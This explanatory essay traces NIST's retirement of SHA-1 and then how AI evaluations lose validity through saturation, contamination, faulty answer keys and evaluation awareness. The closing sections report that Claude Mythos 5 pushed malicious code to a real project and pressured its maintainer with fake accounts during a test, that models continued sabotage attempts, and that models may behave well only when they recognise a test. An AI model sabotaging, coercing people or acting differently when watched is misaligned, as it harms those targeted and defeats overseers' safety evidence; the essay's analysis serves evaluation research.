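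These results weaken the case for measuring a function's lifetime in years. A rule like Leichter's assumes that a function receives about the same amount of expert attention each year. Two years of review had given people some confidence in HAWK, but a model showed in 60 hours of work that this confidence was misplaced. The amount of effort spent attacking a function, and the methods used, would be more informative than its age. The model wasn't responsible for every advance in 2026, though. The jump from 31 to 38 steps of SHA-256 came, according to the papers behind it, from automated search tools for solving systems of logical constraints, which cryptographers had been using for years.

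Like Anthropic, the Chinese AI developer MiniMax reported such results, publishing practical attacks by an internal model in November.

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on December 5 are harder to assess because they named no algorithm. They said that NIST's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of national security systems to move to quantum-resistant algorithms faster. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that officials saw no immediate threat, but researchers expected the attacks to improve.

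Outsiders cannot repeat Walker's exercise for these weaknesses. He could estimate the cost of a SHA-1 collision because Stevens had published an estimate of the work required, and readers could correct Walker's calculation because all his numbers were public. As of December 2026, outsiders have no estimate of the work, and Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, which would give some idea of how fast the attacks are improving. The most useful clue is that the companies have moved up their deadline for replacing the affected cryptography in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

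## How SHA-1 was retired, and which uses stayed allowed

NIST first announced a plan to retire SHA-1 in August 2004, about six months before anyone announced an attack on the full function, and it expects to finish at the end of 2030. Along the way it banned SHA-1 for some purposes but still allowed it for others, so whether a SHA-1 check was officially good enough depended on the date and the check's purpose.

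### Deprecated, disallowed and withdrawn

NIST's guidelines give each algorithm a status. *Transitions* (Barker and Roginsky, 2015) defines a deprecated algorithm as one that people may still use if they accept some risk, and a disallowed algorithm as one that is no longer allowed for the use in question. SHA-1 was deprecated for making new digital signatures from January 2011 and disallowed from January 2014. Agencies could still use it to check older signatures, under a status called "legacy-use".

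Withdrawal is different because it applies to a whole document, whose algorithms may still be sound. When NIST withdrew the original standard in 1995, it also retired SHA-0. But NIST marks the August 2002 text that standardised SHA-256 as withdrawn in February 2004, when an updated text replaced it, and SHA-256 is still approved today. To tell whether a withdrawal affects an algorithm, one has to check whether the replacement document still includes it.

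NIST has proposed to greatly reduce the assurance that legacy use gives. The 2015 definition warned only that there "may be a risk" in relying on old protected data. A draft revision of *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024) recommends that software treat such data by default as no more trustworthy than unprotected data, and make the difference clear to users. A program that found a valid SHA-1 signature on an old contract would then, by default, treat the contract as no more trustworthy than an unsigned one.

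That is harsher than the known attacks justify, since moving an honest person's signature from 2000 to another document would still take a second preimage. But a program usually can't verify that a signature dates from 2000 or that the signer was honest. A court with a paper copy or a witness to the signing could reasonably trust the signature more.

### A timetable that began before the attacks

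The 2004 plan responded to faster computers. In March 2006, a year after Wang's attack, NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 "as soon as practical" for signatures, time stamps and anything else that needs collision resistance. After 2010 they had to use the SHA-2 family for these purposes. They could keep SHA-1 only for message authentication codes, for deriving keys from other secrets and for generating random numbers.

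NIST's *Transitions* (2011), the first edition of the guidelines, then extended the deadline. It let agencies keep making SHA-1 signatures until the end of 2013 but warned that the risk would grow as the date approached. The ban also did not apply where NIST's guidance for a particular protocol allowed SHA-1.

| Date | What NIST did | Best attack on full SHA-1 at the time |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | Planned to phase out SHA-1 by 2010 | Brute force, about 2^80 |
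| March 2006 | Told agencies to stop using it for signatures by the end of 2010 | 2^69 published, 2^63 announced |
| January 2011 | Deprecated it for new signatures until the end of 2013 | 2^69 published, lower figures claimed |
| January 2014 | Ban on new signatures took effect | 2^61 estimated, not carried out |
| December 2022 | Planned to end all remaining use by the end of 2030 | Actual collisions, including a chosen-prefix one that took 2^63.6 |

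The ban on SHA-1 for signatures, the use most exposed to collisions, came three years before the first public collision. But the ban had been postponed from 2010, and Leurent and Peyrin estimate that a rich attacker using their methods could already have found a chosen-prefix collision that year. The delay would have given such an attacker three more years of new signatures to target.

Even without the attacks by Wang and her successors, SHA-1 would have lost its approval for new signatures at the start of 2014. NIST accepted 80 bits of security for new signatures until the end of 2013, and required 112 from then on. SHA-1's output is too short to provide more than 80 bits against collisions.

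In the draft, Barker and Roginsky propose to retire SHA-224 and the other approved 224-bit hash functions in 2030, on the same date as SHA-1. Nobody has published a collision for any of the 224-bit functions, but they offer 112 bits of security against collisions, and NIST plans to move to 128. NIST may retire a function only because computers have become faster and it wants a larger margin, so a retirement date isn't evidence that anyone has broken the function.

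### The unfinished last step

In December 2022, NIST promised that by the end of 2030 it would publish FIPS 180-5, a new version of the hash standard without SHA-1; revise its transition guidelines, SP 800-131A; and produce a strategy for the programmes that test cryptographic products. Six months earlier, NIST (2022) had asked the public how a ban would affect products already in use. NIST confirmed in its *Decision to Revise FIPS 180-4, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2023) that it would remove SHA-1, but noted that work on the new text had not begun.

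Neither of the first two documents seems to have appeared in final form. In March 2026 NIST still listed the 2015 edition of the hash standard as current, with a note about the planned revision. NIST's *Completed Reviews* page, last updated in May 2026, lists no step on that standard after the 2023 decision. The guidelines got as far as the draft of October 2024, and public comments closed that December. NIST announced neither document in its *News & Updates* between June 25 and October 22, 2026. About half of NIST's eight-year transition period has now passed.

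The delay doesn't extend anybody's deadline. The federal government buys cryptographic modules, the components that handle a product's encryption and hashing, only if they have passed NIST's tests, and the makers must renew this approval every five years. At the end of 2030, NIST will move every module that still has SHA-1 as an approved algorithm to a historical list, and Chris Celi of NIST said the government will not be allowed to buy those modules. An approval from late 2026 would normally last until late 2031, so companies applying now have to allow for the cut-off. Celi advised them to apply well ahead of it because applications tend to pile up before a deadline.

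People will still need SHA-1 after the 2030 deadline to read and check older data. Although it will lose its approval, SHA-1's specification will remain available in an archived copy of the old standard, according to NIST's *Announcement of Proposal to Revise FIPS 180-4, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)*.

### How website certificates moved

NIST's rules bind federal agencies, but most certificate authorities are private companies. On January 23, 2014, three weeks after NIST's ban on new SHA-1 signatures took effect, one of these companies, VeriSign, issued a certificate with a SHA-1 signature for NIST's own website. Netcraft's *NIST continues using SHA-1 algorithm after banning it* (2014) reported this and found another SHA-1 certificate from that year on the agency's file-transfer service. NIST didn't make the signature on the website's certificate, but it was relying on the kind of new signature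 it had told others not to make.

Softpedia's *Many US government organizations use newly issued certificates signed with SHA-1* (2014) listed the federal health insurance website, the Navy and several bankruptcy courts among these organizations. The Hacker News (2014) reported that 98 per cent of encrypted websites still used SHA-1 in February 2014. By then, SHA-256 had been a federal standard for more than eleven years, and Wang's attack had been public for nine years.

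A website had little reason to be the first to switch from SHA-1 to SHA-256. It would lose visitors whose old software could not read SHA-256 certificates, and switching would do almost nothing to protect the rest. As with MD5 in 2008, forged certificates would work as long as browsers accepted the weak hash function, and only the browser makers could change that.

Microsoft acted first, announcing in November 2013 that Windows would stop accepting SHA-1 website certificates in 2017 and that issuers should stop selling them a year earlier. Google and Mozilla followed in September 2014. Google's plan was more forceful because Chrome would start showing weaker security indicators within months, long before the final date, for sites whose SHA-1 certificates expired too late.

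Some issuers wanted more time. In October 2015 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, was considering a proposal from Symantec to allow new SHA-1 certificates throughout 2016 for customers who could not switch. The argument for waiting was that criminals could not yet afford a collision attack. That month Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin published a much lower estimate of the cost, which removed that argument, and the backers withdrew the proposal.

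The forum's rules therefore barred authorities from issuing SHA-1 certificates after 2015. Browsers were due to reject the certificates from January 1, 2017, which SecurityWeek, a trade news site, mistakenly gives as the date when authorities stopped issuing them. The first public collision appeared less than eight weeks after that date.

The move away from SHA-1 was less complete outside browsers. In 2017, Stevens and colleagues noted that the forum's rules did not cover other systems that used the same kind of certificate, including up to 10 per cent of credit card payment systems. Some certificate authorities had also withdrawn old root certificates from browsers' lists so that the rules would no longer apply and they could keep issuing SHA-1 certificates for older devices. In January 2020, Leurent and Peyrin found that many applications still supported SHA-1 signatures, even though browsers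 rejected SHA-1 certificates.

### Message authentication without collision resistance

Many uses of SHA-1 were never signatures. The best known is HMAC, a way for two parties who share a secret key to check that nobody has altered a message between them. Suppose a shop sends a payment instruction to its bank. The shop's software hashes the key together with the instruction, then hashes the key together with the result:

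HMAC(K, m) = H(K₂ ‖ H(K₁ ‖ m))

Here m is the message, H is the hash function, K₁ and K₂ are two fixed variants of the secret key K, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The shop sends the final hash value along with the instruction. The bank, which has the same key, repeats the calculation and compares its result with the value the shop sent.

An attacker who wants to change the amount has to produce the right value for the changed instruction. An ordinary collision doesn't help, because searching for one requires knowing the state in which the function starts processing the message, and in HMAC that state depends on the secret key. The attacker therefore can't test candidates on rented graphics cards and has to get the shop or the bank to compute values instead.

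Polk and colleagues discuss attacks on HMAC in their 2011 guidance for the IETF, a body that sets internet standards. The best attack they cite on HMAC with SHA-0 recovers only part of the key. The attacker needs 2^84 values from someone who holds the key and must also perform 2^60 computations. If the key holder answered a billion requests per second, supplying those values would take about 600 million years. Researchers published the attack in 2006, when finding an ordinary SHA-0 collision took about 2^36 computations, so SHA-0 was already useless for signatures but still hard to attack in HMAC.

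### The dispute over partial validity

At NIST's 2005 workshop, the panel on SHA-1 debated whether policy should distinguish between uses of SHA-1. Hugo Krawczyk of IBM, one of HMAC's designers, thought that collisions mainly threatened signatures that a third party has to verify, perhaps in court. He warned against banning SHA-1 outright for any application while there was no clearly better alternative. Steven Bellovin wouldn't have minded keeping it for HMAC and key derivation, especially where SHA-256 was noticeably slower.

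Chang and Dworkin report that Niels Ferguson of Microsoft was "very much against" sorting applications into safe and unsafe ones. Each application has its own threats and needs its own analysis, which takes time and expertise that he would rather have spent on the next generation of hash functions. He agreed that SHA-1's use at the time was not a big problem, and he did not claim that HMAC was in danger.

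So far the attacks have fit the distinction that Krawczyk and Bellovin drew. Collisions became practical, but nobody has published a practical preimage attack on SHA-1 or a practical attack on HMAC-SHA-1. An organisation that kept using SHA-1 in HMAC after 2005 has had 21 more years of use from it.

Separating safe uses from unsafe ones was harder than it seemed. At the same workshop, John Kelsey described a way to cheat with a published hash value. Suppose an investor publishes the hash of a prediction and promises to reveal the text after the event. With enough collisions computed in advance, the investor can wait for the result, write a "prediction" that begins with it, and add an ending that produces the published hash value. This use involves no signature, and someone sorting applications might easily have considered it safe because the hash is published before the false prediction is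 written.

Krawczyk was wrong about one use. He thought that IKE, a protocol that sets up keys for private network connections, could keep using SHA-1 because it did not need collision resistance. In 2016 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent showed that collisions could undermine the way IKE and similar protocols confirm who is at the other end. The danger was remote only because of the time limit on a connection.

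The two sides differed less in their practical advice than in their arguments. Ferguson advised programmers to go straight to SHA-256 in new applications, and most of the panel agreed. For a new system his case is strong, because a programmer who picks a function with all three properties doesn't need to work out which ones the system uses. For a working system, working that out may well take less effort than replacing the function, but the analysis has to be right, and somebody has to repeat it when the system changes.

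People are still analyzing whether particular protocols can safely use SHA-1. In January 2026 a programmer asked about SHA-1 on a mailing list for OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library (Goldman 2026, *Openssl 3.5 FIPS and SHA-1*). Martin Bonner replied that the safe rule for a new protocol is to choose a collision-resistant function in case it turns out to need one, but that "careful analysis" may show an existing protocol to be secure. His answer is close to the 2005 panel's position.

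NIST sided with Krawczyk for most of this time but will end up with Ferguson's result. Under the 2024 draft, creating new HMAC values with SHA-1 is deprecated until the end of 2030 and disallowed afterwards. In its plan, NIST justified ending the remaining uses by citing increasingly severe attacks and "SHA-1 is a Shambles". That is a weak reason to stop using SHA-1 in HMAC, because Leurent and Peyrin attacked signatures and their collision gives no way to forge an HMAC value. A better reason is that SHA-256 is available everywhere, so keeping an exception that programmers may misunderstand now has much less benefit. HMAC itself will remain in use with other hash functions.

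### Why it took so long

Bellovin estimated in 2005 that each change would take at least five to seven years. By that estimate, the move to SHA-256 could have finished between 2010 and 2012, but websites moved between 2014 and 2017.

The move away from SHA-1 was slow partly because certificate issuers and computer makers were waiting for each other. Workshop participants said they were "stuck" with SHA-1 certificates because few computers could read any other kind. If an issuer had sold SHA-256 certificates, many visitors to its customers' sites would have been unable to connect. Computer makers were under little pressure to support certificates that hardly anyone used.

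Hardware made the changeover harder. The smart cards that the federal government was about to issue to its staff had no room for both an old and a new certificate along with their other data. People can update a laptop that can't read new certificates, but a card or payment terminal may stay in use unchanged for many years. One participant thought that software suppliers would be easier to persuade than users, because "users don't like to touch working systems".

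The browser makers' deadlines ended this deadlock. Nearly all encrypted websites used SHA-1 in February 2014, and three years later browsers were rejecting it. By 2014 most computers had gained support for SHA-256 through ordinary replacement and updates, so the same change might have taken longer if it had started in 2005. The quick change after 2014 suggests that much of the remaining delay came from the lack of a date that site owners couldn't ignore.

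Supporting both functions during a changeover has its own danger. When two programs connect, they compare lists of the algorithms they support and choose one that appears on both. An attacker who can interfere with these first messages may be able to hide the stronger options, so that two modern programs fall back to SHA-1. Keeping SHA-1 available for old devices can therefore weaken connections that don't involve those devices. For this reason, Ferguson urged people in 2005 to design the negotiation so that it would not automatically select a weak algorithm.

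NIST is still closing off such fallbacks. On November 19, NIST (2026) announced how it will revise its guidelines for TLS, the protocol that secures connections to websites. It will not generally allow TLS 1.0 and 1.1, the old versions that depend most heavily on SHA-1. In version 1.2, it expects to deprecate or disallow the sets of algorithms that include SHA-1, which use it mainly for HMAC. A supplier will need an "exceptional justification" to keep version 1.0 or 1.1 in a module for servers outside government.

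### Replacements

The August 2002 standard gave SHA-1's users three official alternatives, SHA-256, SHA-384 and SHA-512, and NIST named these as SHA-1's successors in 2004. But in 2005 the new functions had not received much public study. Participants at the workshop pointed out that cryptographers had concentrated on SHA-1 because it was the more promising target, and Arjen Lenstra complained that NIST had not released the design details of SHA-256.

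NIST therefore organised an open competition for a function that did not come from the NSA. It invited entries in 2007, received 64, and in October 2012 chose Keccak, designed by a team of European cryptographers. Keccak became the SHA-3 standard in August 2015. It chains blocks differently from SHA-1 and SHA-2, keeping a state of 1,600 bits, far longer than the hash value, and outputting only part of it. People at the workshop had asked for a larger state and a final state that differs from the hash value.

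The SHA-3 competition was too slow for an emergency. In 2005, Orr Dunkelman gave SHA-256 five to ten years, and SHA-3 was ready only at the end of that period. If SHA-256 had lasted only five years, users would have had to abandon it five years before its replacement became a standard.

SHA-256 remained secure, so SHA-3 became a backup, not a replacement. NIST changed its rules to let agencies use hash functions from either standard, and its policy since 2012 has been that there is no need to move from SHA-2 to SHA-3. The backup is useful because a new attack on SHA-2's chained design would probably not work against SHA-3's Keccak design.

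### Repairs for people who could not switch

Some cryptographers tried to make SHA-1 signatures safer without replacing the function. Krawczyk proposed randomised hashing, which builds on the precaution Kaliski had recommended. The signer adds a fresh random value to the document before hashing it, and sends the value with the signature.

NIST published guidelines for the method in 2009 and withdrew them on December 15, 2022, the day it announced the end of SHA-1. A public consultation on the withdrawal had drawn no comments, which suggests that few organisations depended on the method. Ferguson had predicted this, saying that patches "do not work well in the practical sense". Both the signing and the checking software have to support the random value, and anyone who can update both could install SHA-256 instead.

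A later repair was easier to adopt because only the recipient has to install it. Marc Stevens developed software that can detect whether a file belongs to a colliding pair without having the other file. Collision attacks rely on a small number of efficient patterns of differences between the two files. The software applies each pattern to the file and checks whether the result collides with the original. The chance of this happening with an ordinary file is negligible.

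When Google announced the 2017 collision, it used such detection to protect Gmail and its other office services, and offered the public a free version. GitHub, the largest site for sharing Git repositories, began checking uploads that March. In May, Git itself adopted a version of SHA-1 with built-in detection.

The software gives the same hash value as before for every normal file, so nothing else in the system has to change, as it would with a new hash function. But it recognises only attacks built on patterns its authors know. Published attacks use these patterns because ones that need less computation are hard to find, which is some reassurance. An attacker with a new, secret method could still get past it, and tests on known collisions can't show how likely that is.

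### Git

Git is probably the most important system that still uses SHA-1 for identification. It hashes every version of a file and combines these hashes into the hash of a commit, a snapshot of the whole project. Each commit also includes the hash of the one before it, so a single 40-character hash identifies the complete contents of a project and its history.

This makes SHA-1 unusually hard to remove. A website can replace its certificate, but Git's identifiers are part of the data. If a project changes its hash function, every identifier in its history changes, along with links from bug reports, release notes and other projects. Git has been able to create repositories based on SHA-256 since October 2020, and its developers stopped describing the feature as experimental in 2023. At first the two kinds of repository could not exchange history, so a team that chose SHA-256 cut itself off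 from nearly everyone else's tools. The developers plan to make SHA-256 the default for new projects in version 3.0, but that would not by itself convert existing ones. *Git Hash Chain Malleability* (Delgado, October 2026) still described SHA-1 as the default in most repositories.

Programmers also use these identifiers as a security measure. A program that always fetches the latest version of somebody else's code will also fetch any malicious change. To prevent this, a programmer can pin the code, so that the program accepts only one particular commit. GitHub has advised its users to pin components for its automation service this way, because a release name, unlike a full commit identifier, can be moved to different code. AI developers do the same with models. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, keeps models in Git repositories and lets users request a fixed version by its commit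 identifier.

How well pinning works depends on whom the programmer distrusts. If a thief takes over an honest author's account, the thief can publish new commits, but replacing the pinned one unnoticed would require a second preimage, which is still out of reach. GitHub's advice has mentioned the difficulty of producing a SHA-1 collision, which understates the protection in this case. If the author is dishonest from the start, a collision could be enough. The author could prepare two versions with the same identifier, show reviewers the harmless one and give the other to selected users. Git's collision detection is then the main technical barrier.

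Large model files have some extra protection because the system Hugging Face has used to store them identifies each file by its SHA-256 hash. But in an ordinary repository, the commit identifier that ties these files to their code and settings is still a SHA-1 hash. A developer who wants to guard against a dishonest author can record the SHA-256 hash of every file in the version they reviewed and check each later download against those hashes.

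## How an AI evaluation loses its validity

A matching SHA-256 hash shows a developer that a downloaded model is the file they reviewed, but not what the model can do or how it will behave. Developers learn that from evaluations, which test the model itself.

The most common kind of AI evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre reviewed about 110 critical studies of benchmarks in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). They note that scores are central to how companies release and market new models. Benchmarks will also help regulators decide which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk under the EU's AI Act.

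Developers also use evaluations to judge how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which presented a new programming benchmark, described the ability to complete such tasks unaided as a key part of the company's "Medium" risk level for autonomy. Other safety tests check for bad behaviour instead of ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether Anthropic's models would continue a sabotage attempt already under way. If a model rarely misbehaves in such tests, its developer has an argument for releasing it.

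### Valid for what?

A check is valid for a stated use to the degree that passing it supports the conclusion people draw. Suppose a model fixes 80% of the bugs in a benchmark taken from Python projects. That is good evidence that it can fix many other Python bugs, weaker evidence that it can write a new program in another language, and almost no evidence that it will leave a company's data alone while it works.

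An evaluation can lose validity by passing a model it should fail, which is called false acceptance. This happens when a model has seen the answers during training, when a developer games the scoring, or when a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. An evaluation can also lose validity through saturation, when the leading models all score so close to the top that it no longer distinguishes them. A hash collision causes only the first kind of failure, because the check accepts a file it should reject.

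If every model scores 97% on an evaluation, they may all have mastered the task or memorised the questions, and the score alone doesn't show which.

### Benchmarks that fill up

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, was released in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. The technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. The model also solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated 14 months after its release.

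*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced 3,000 expert-level questions in dozens of subjects because models already scored over 90% on popular older tests. Its makers meant it to be "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The best score in early 2025 was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. By then the makers had released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. The testing company Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October.

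The starting score of 8% was low partly because of how the organisers chose the questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the organisers kept only questions that five selected models had failed. Those models were bound to do badly, and any later model had an advantage over them. The final set, described in *Nature* by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), was also smaller, at 2,500 questions. These differences make the comparison rough, but they can hardly explain most of a rise from 8% to 74.2%.

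Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common saturation is. They took the five best scores on each of 60 text benchmarks and calculated an index:

S = exp(−(Δ/SE)²)

Here Δ is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of that gap, roughly the difference that luck alone would produce. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to SE. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7 or more, which the study classes as high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

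That count depends heavily on how the index treats the number of questions in a benchmark. A test with more questions has a smaller standard error, so to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root. A benchmark with 500 questions therefore counts as if it had about 22. If the best model scores 95% on it and the fifth-best 92%, the index is 0.85, which is high. With all 500 questions counted, it would be 0.02, which is low. When the team counted every question in all 60 benchmarks, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although the ranking from most to least saturated remained similar. So the study is better evidence about which benchmarks are most saturated than about how many are.

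The index is also high if five models all score 30%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because a better model could still outscore the five. A benchmark is saturated only if the scores are also close to the highest anyone can expect.

Older benchmarks were saturated more often (55% of those over five years old, against 43% of those under two), but the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, though this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. The result is plausible, since models can get better at a task even when secrecy keeps the answers out of their training data.

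Two models with nearly identical scores on a saturated benchmark may differ widely in ability. On MaScQA, an older test of materials science, two of the Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9%. *FrontierMat* (2026), a harder benchmark in the same field, separated them by 18.7 points. MaScQA could no longer help a laboratory choose between the two, but it may still be valid for someone who only wants to know whether a model can answer questions of that difficulty.

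### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can fail well before scores approach 100%. In SWE-bench Verified, a model gets a bug report and the code of an open-source Python project, and writes a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see. To build the benchmark, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

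They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests required details that weren't in the bug report. In one case, a correct fix would fail unless it contained a function named `get_annotation`. Other tests checked for repairs beyond those described in the report.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that could fix every bug but had no inside knowledge might score no higher than about 84%, three points above the best score at the time.

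OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that questions or answers from the benchmark had got into models' training data. It used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact wording from the problem. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the bug report did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

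Faulty tests and leaked answers make each other worse. The tests reject good work from a model that hasn't seen the answers, but accept a fix from one that has. Near the top of the scale, an extra point may therefore reflect better memory of the answers rather than better programming.

OpenAI didn't estimate how many points contamination had added, and a model that memorized some of the fixes may still have solved the other problems without recalling the answers. But other evaluators also doubt the benchmark. Epoch AI's results page for it, *SWE-bench Verified*, carries the label "Flawed".

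OpenAI had tied this kind of programming to one of its risk levels, so a faulty test that understates what a model can do may also understate the safety risk.

### Gaming and memory

Contamination can be accidental, because developers train models on huge amounts of public text, whereas gaming is deliberate. Wohnig and colleagues mention allegations, which are weak evidence, that Meta's Llama 4 gained from training on paraphrased test questions. They also object that developers can choose which results to publish, and propose secret, supervised tests with regularly renewed questions.

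Publishing only the best result can raise a benchmark score considerably, even if no answers have leaked. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on a 100-question benchmark, and each version can solve 80% of problems of that kind. Luck will typically move each score about four points up or down. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average, so publishing only that score will overstate the model's ability by about seven points.

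Memorisation does not always make a model's score less valid. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Many of the problems rely on formulas from published papers, yet most agents did about as well without internet access as with it. The team concluded that the models had memorised large parts of the physics literature. That is useful to a physicist who wants a calculation done, and would be a problem only for somebody using the score to judge whether a model could derive the formulas itself.

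Remembering the answers to the 50 problems would be different. As far as Chandra and colleagues knew, none of the answers was public at the time of the test. But some of the experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so the team could not rule out a leak.

### When the answer key is wrong

GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 physics problems right. The team had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. In every case, the corrected solution agreed with the model's answer.

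A faulty answer key makes a benchmark fail a model that it should pass, which is the opposite of a false acceptance. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, checked how often this happens. Physicists from the relevant subfields examined questions from six benchmarks. For the first four in the table below, they reviewed only the questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had got wrong on every attempt. For the last two, they reviewed every question in their sample and could not count grading errors separately.

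| Benchmark | Faulty question or key | Correct answer marked wrong | Model really wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | Unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | Unknown | 2 |

Only 19 of these 308 cases were the model's own mistakes. Many of the grading errors came from software that failed to recognise equivalent formulas. One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls, each of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6) and got no credit because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

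HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. In an audit, physicists removed 86 faulty questions from the original 202. GPT-5.6 Sol's score then rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, mainly because the test was shorter. On an average attempt, the model got about 95 questions right on the original test and about 91 on the remaining 116 questions.

That correction is fair if the 86 questions really were faulty. However, the physicists had no reason to review the questions on which the model was marked correct. If the answer key was wrong and the model gave the same wrong answer, the question stayed in and counted in the model's favour.

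Of the three benchmarks built from experts' original questions (HLE-Physics, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt), CritPt had the largest gap between reported and corrected scores. The model's reported score on this set of research-level physics challenges was 32.3%, and its corrected score was 87.5%. Unclear questions were not the main reason for the gap. The model scored 82.6% on 56 of the 70 challenges, in their original wording, when Ansari and colleagues graded it against answers their own experts had derived. The researchers didn't have the official answer key, so they couldn't show exactly where the official grading had gone wrong.

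Errors in an answer key can also hide saturation. With a score of 47.3%, HLE-Physics seemed to have plenty of difficult questions left for future models, but many of the apparent failures were on questions that a model could only be marked right on by giving the same wrong answer as the key. Developers who train their models to do better on such a benchmark may teach them to give wrong answers.

### Rare failures behind a high score

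An evaluation with a perfect answer key can still mislead people who need a model to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested models on 544 tasks that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. In one task, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones in the foreground with no steam rising from them.

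The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. They succeeded at least once in every group, so they were clearly capable of the tasks.

Much of that drop is simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time, and 50 in a row only 22% of the time. A company might reasonably use such a model to draft answers that a person then checks, but relying on the same 97% to run a 50-step process unsupervised would be a false acceptance.

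Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the figures don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Reading images was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, so a company that uses models only for text may see fewer errors.

### Models that recognise a test

In safety tests, a model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

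In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted. AISI then tested other models in simulations of the same situation. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often and more often said they were being tested.

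The newer models behaved better either because Anthropic had trained them to or because they recognised that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagreed about which explanation was right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

A good result on a safety test is much weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose an unsafe model would misbehave in one real situation out of ten, and the test has 50 scenarios. If the model can't tell the test from reality, it has about a 0.5% chance of getting through without misbehaving. If it recognises nine out of ten scenarios as tests and behaves well in those, the chance is about 60%.

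Suppose a developer initially thought that the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a safe model would always pass. The same 50 good results would lower the chance that the model is unsafe to 0.5% if it can't recognise tests, but only to 38% if it can.

Bad results lose less of their validity. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that it is in a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often wrote in its reasoning that the people involved were imaginary, but gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The July incident supports their advice, because the people Mythos 5 targeted were real.

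A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its output, or call a real task a test, so its remarks about being tested are only a rough guide to what it has recognised. An increase in these remarks is a reason to doubt good results, but it can't show how many of those results were false acceptances.

AISI's sabotage tests are hard to interpret for the same reason. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI asked readers to treat these results with caution, partly because models were becoming more aware of evaluations. Opus 4.7 may have scored zero because it is safer than the others, or because it is better at spotting a test.

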